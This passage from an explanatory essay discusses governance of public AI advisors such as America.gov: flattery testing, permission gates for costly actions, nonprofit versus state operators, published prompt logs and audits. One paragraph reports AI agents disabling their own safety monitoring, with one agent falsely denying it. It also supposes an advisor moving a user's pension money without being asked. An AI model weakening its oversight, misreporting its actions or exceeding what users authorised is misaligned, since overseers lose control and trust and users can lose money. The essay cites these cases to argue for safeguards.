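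Testers can measure flattery the way they measure commercial influence, by asking about the two funds with and without a sentence saying the user likes Fund B. Managers should judge the advisor by what its users end up paying and use satisfaction surveys mainly to find confusing explanations.

### When the advisor can act

An advisor that can carry out decisions may do more than the user meant. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said harmless over-persistence might explain the behavior, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

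Those agents weren't advising consumers, but a public advisor could misread its users in the same way. A worker who says "sort out my old pensions" might only want a list of them. If the advisor moved the money instead, the worker could lose a guaranteed income that no other provider would offer.

America.gov's plans contain a subtler example. The site now tells newlyweds how to change their names. In 2027, a single upload of a marriage certificate is supposed to reach every agency that needs it. Marriage can reduce benefits such as Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled and pays a married couple less than two single people. Recipients have to report a marriage anyway, but someone who only wanted a new passport should know that the upload will also start a review of their benefits.

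The software around the model should therefore ask for permission before any step that is expensive or hard to reverse, and the model shouldn't be able to change that rule. If it asked before every small step, people would soon click through without reading. A waiting period of a few days before moving a pension would give the worker time to object. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* called the current site useful but said that handling passports and Medicare would require a lot more trust.

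### A state agency or a nonprofit

A nonprofit loses nothing when it tells someone to appeal a government decision. Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, for example, helps people challenge decisions about their benefits. A nonprofit's chatbot could also contradict a president without seeming to speak for the state.

But nonprofits depend on their funders. Suppose one spends $10 million a year, of which $4 million comes from a single foundation and $2 million from retailers whose links it displays. Even if the foundation never asked for anything, the staff might soften a report on an AI company whose shares it holds, because they know that offending it could cost them two fifths of their budget. Like Consumer Reports' commissions, the retailers' money would give the nonprofit a reason to favor answers that end in a purchase. Government grants would bring back the state's influence.

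A nonprofit advisor could refuse money from sellers and AI companies and limit any one donor to, say, 5% of its budget. It would then need at least twenty donors or a large membership. Membership fees create the fewest conflicts of interest, but an advisor that only members could use would exclude many poorer people. An endowment would make it more independent. If the endowment could safely pay out 4% a year, it would need $250 million to cover an annual budget of $10 million.

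A state agency has steadier funding than a nonprofit while it keeps its political support, and it can ask legislators for the power to demand data from sellers. In the United States, freedom-of-information law applies to federal agencies but not to most nonprofits. The state therefore seems better suited to run an advisor on electricity plans or flights, where it usually has little stake in the user's choice. A nonprofit is the better choice for advice on benefits, tax disputes and comparisons that include the state's own pension fund. A government could fund the nonprofit with a long-term grant, so that one unwelcome answer wouldn't put the next year's money at risk.

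### Would safeguards have settled the America.gov dispute?

Statutory independence would have made political interference less likely, but America.gov has little, since a White House team built the site. Other federal technology teams have also lost their separate standing. The administration closed 18F and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Website Fixes Lined Up by America by Design Order*.

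Frazier and Reddie's proposed commission on government AI is one model for a more independent body. It would copy the US Sentencing Commission, where no party can hold more than a bare majority of seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. But an independent operator could still have written a clumsy rule against political questions, and the public wouldn't have known why the answers changed. Legal protections can also weaken when seats stay empty. Bureaucracy Times reports that in October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, a regulator designed for five members, changed its rules so that a single commissioner could form a quorum.

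Published instructions with a dated log of every change would have come closest to settling the matter. Anyone could have checked whether a rule on political subjects appeared during the president's speech and disappeared that evening. The log would also need to record which model gave each kind of answer, when a supplier updated it and when the site reused stored replies. Otherwise, even if the prompt hadn't changed, several explanations would still be possible. Publication is practical, since xAI, then Grok's developer, began publishing its system prompts in 2025.

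The usual objection to publishing the rules is that people would use them to manipulate the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators shouldn't accept such claims without scrutiny, and that different audiences can see different amounts of detail. The public could read the rules on political subjects and benefits, while only auditors could see the defenses against fraud.

A log also depends on the agency's record-keeping. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance that exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. That guidance concerns officials' own use of AI, but Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies without such records shield their decisions from oversight. A law on public advisors should require the operator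 to keep its instructions to the advisor permanently, even though it deletes users' conversations.

An outside auditor could have tested whether chance was a good explanation. If a model with fixed settings refuses the election question 20% of the time, the probability of ten refusals in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten refusals at noon and ten answers at six would mean that something had changed. The auditor would have to bypass the stored answers, because otherwise ten identical questions could return one reply ten times. Reporters asked too few questions for this kind of test. Even with a good test, the auditor would still have needed the log to find out who made the change.

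If a nonprofit and a few states had run similar services on the same federal records, users could have compared the answers immediately. The dispute would have remained unresolved, but it would have mattered less. Comparing answers would be more valuable for benefits than for elections, but the other operators would need access to the systems that decide who qualifies. *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) reports that former officials have called for changes to those systems. If the changes gave outside advisors access, people could check the government's answer before relying on it.

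A right to human review would not have helped with the election answers, since nobody had lost a benefit or a passport. It will matter much more once the site handles applications. The order keeps telephone, mail and walk-in service, and Kniep says a person will still review passport applications. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service's experience suggests that such a right does little good without enough staff. If 10 million people applied through the site each year and 1% asked for a review, half-hour reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time employees working 1,600 hours a year. If each review took five hours, the government would need more than 300 employees.
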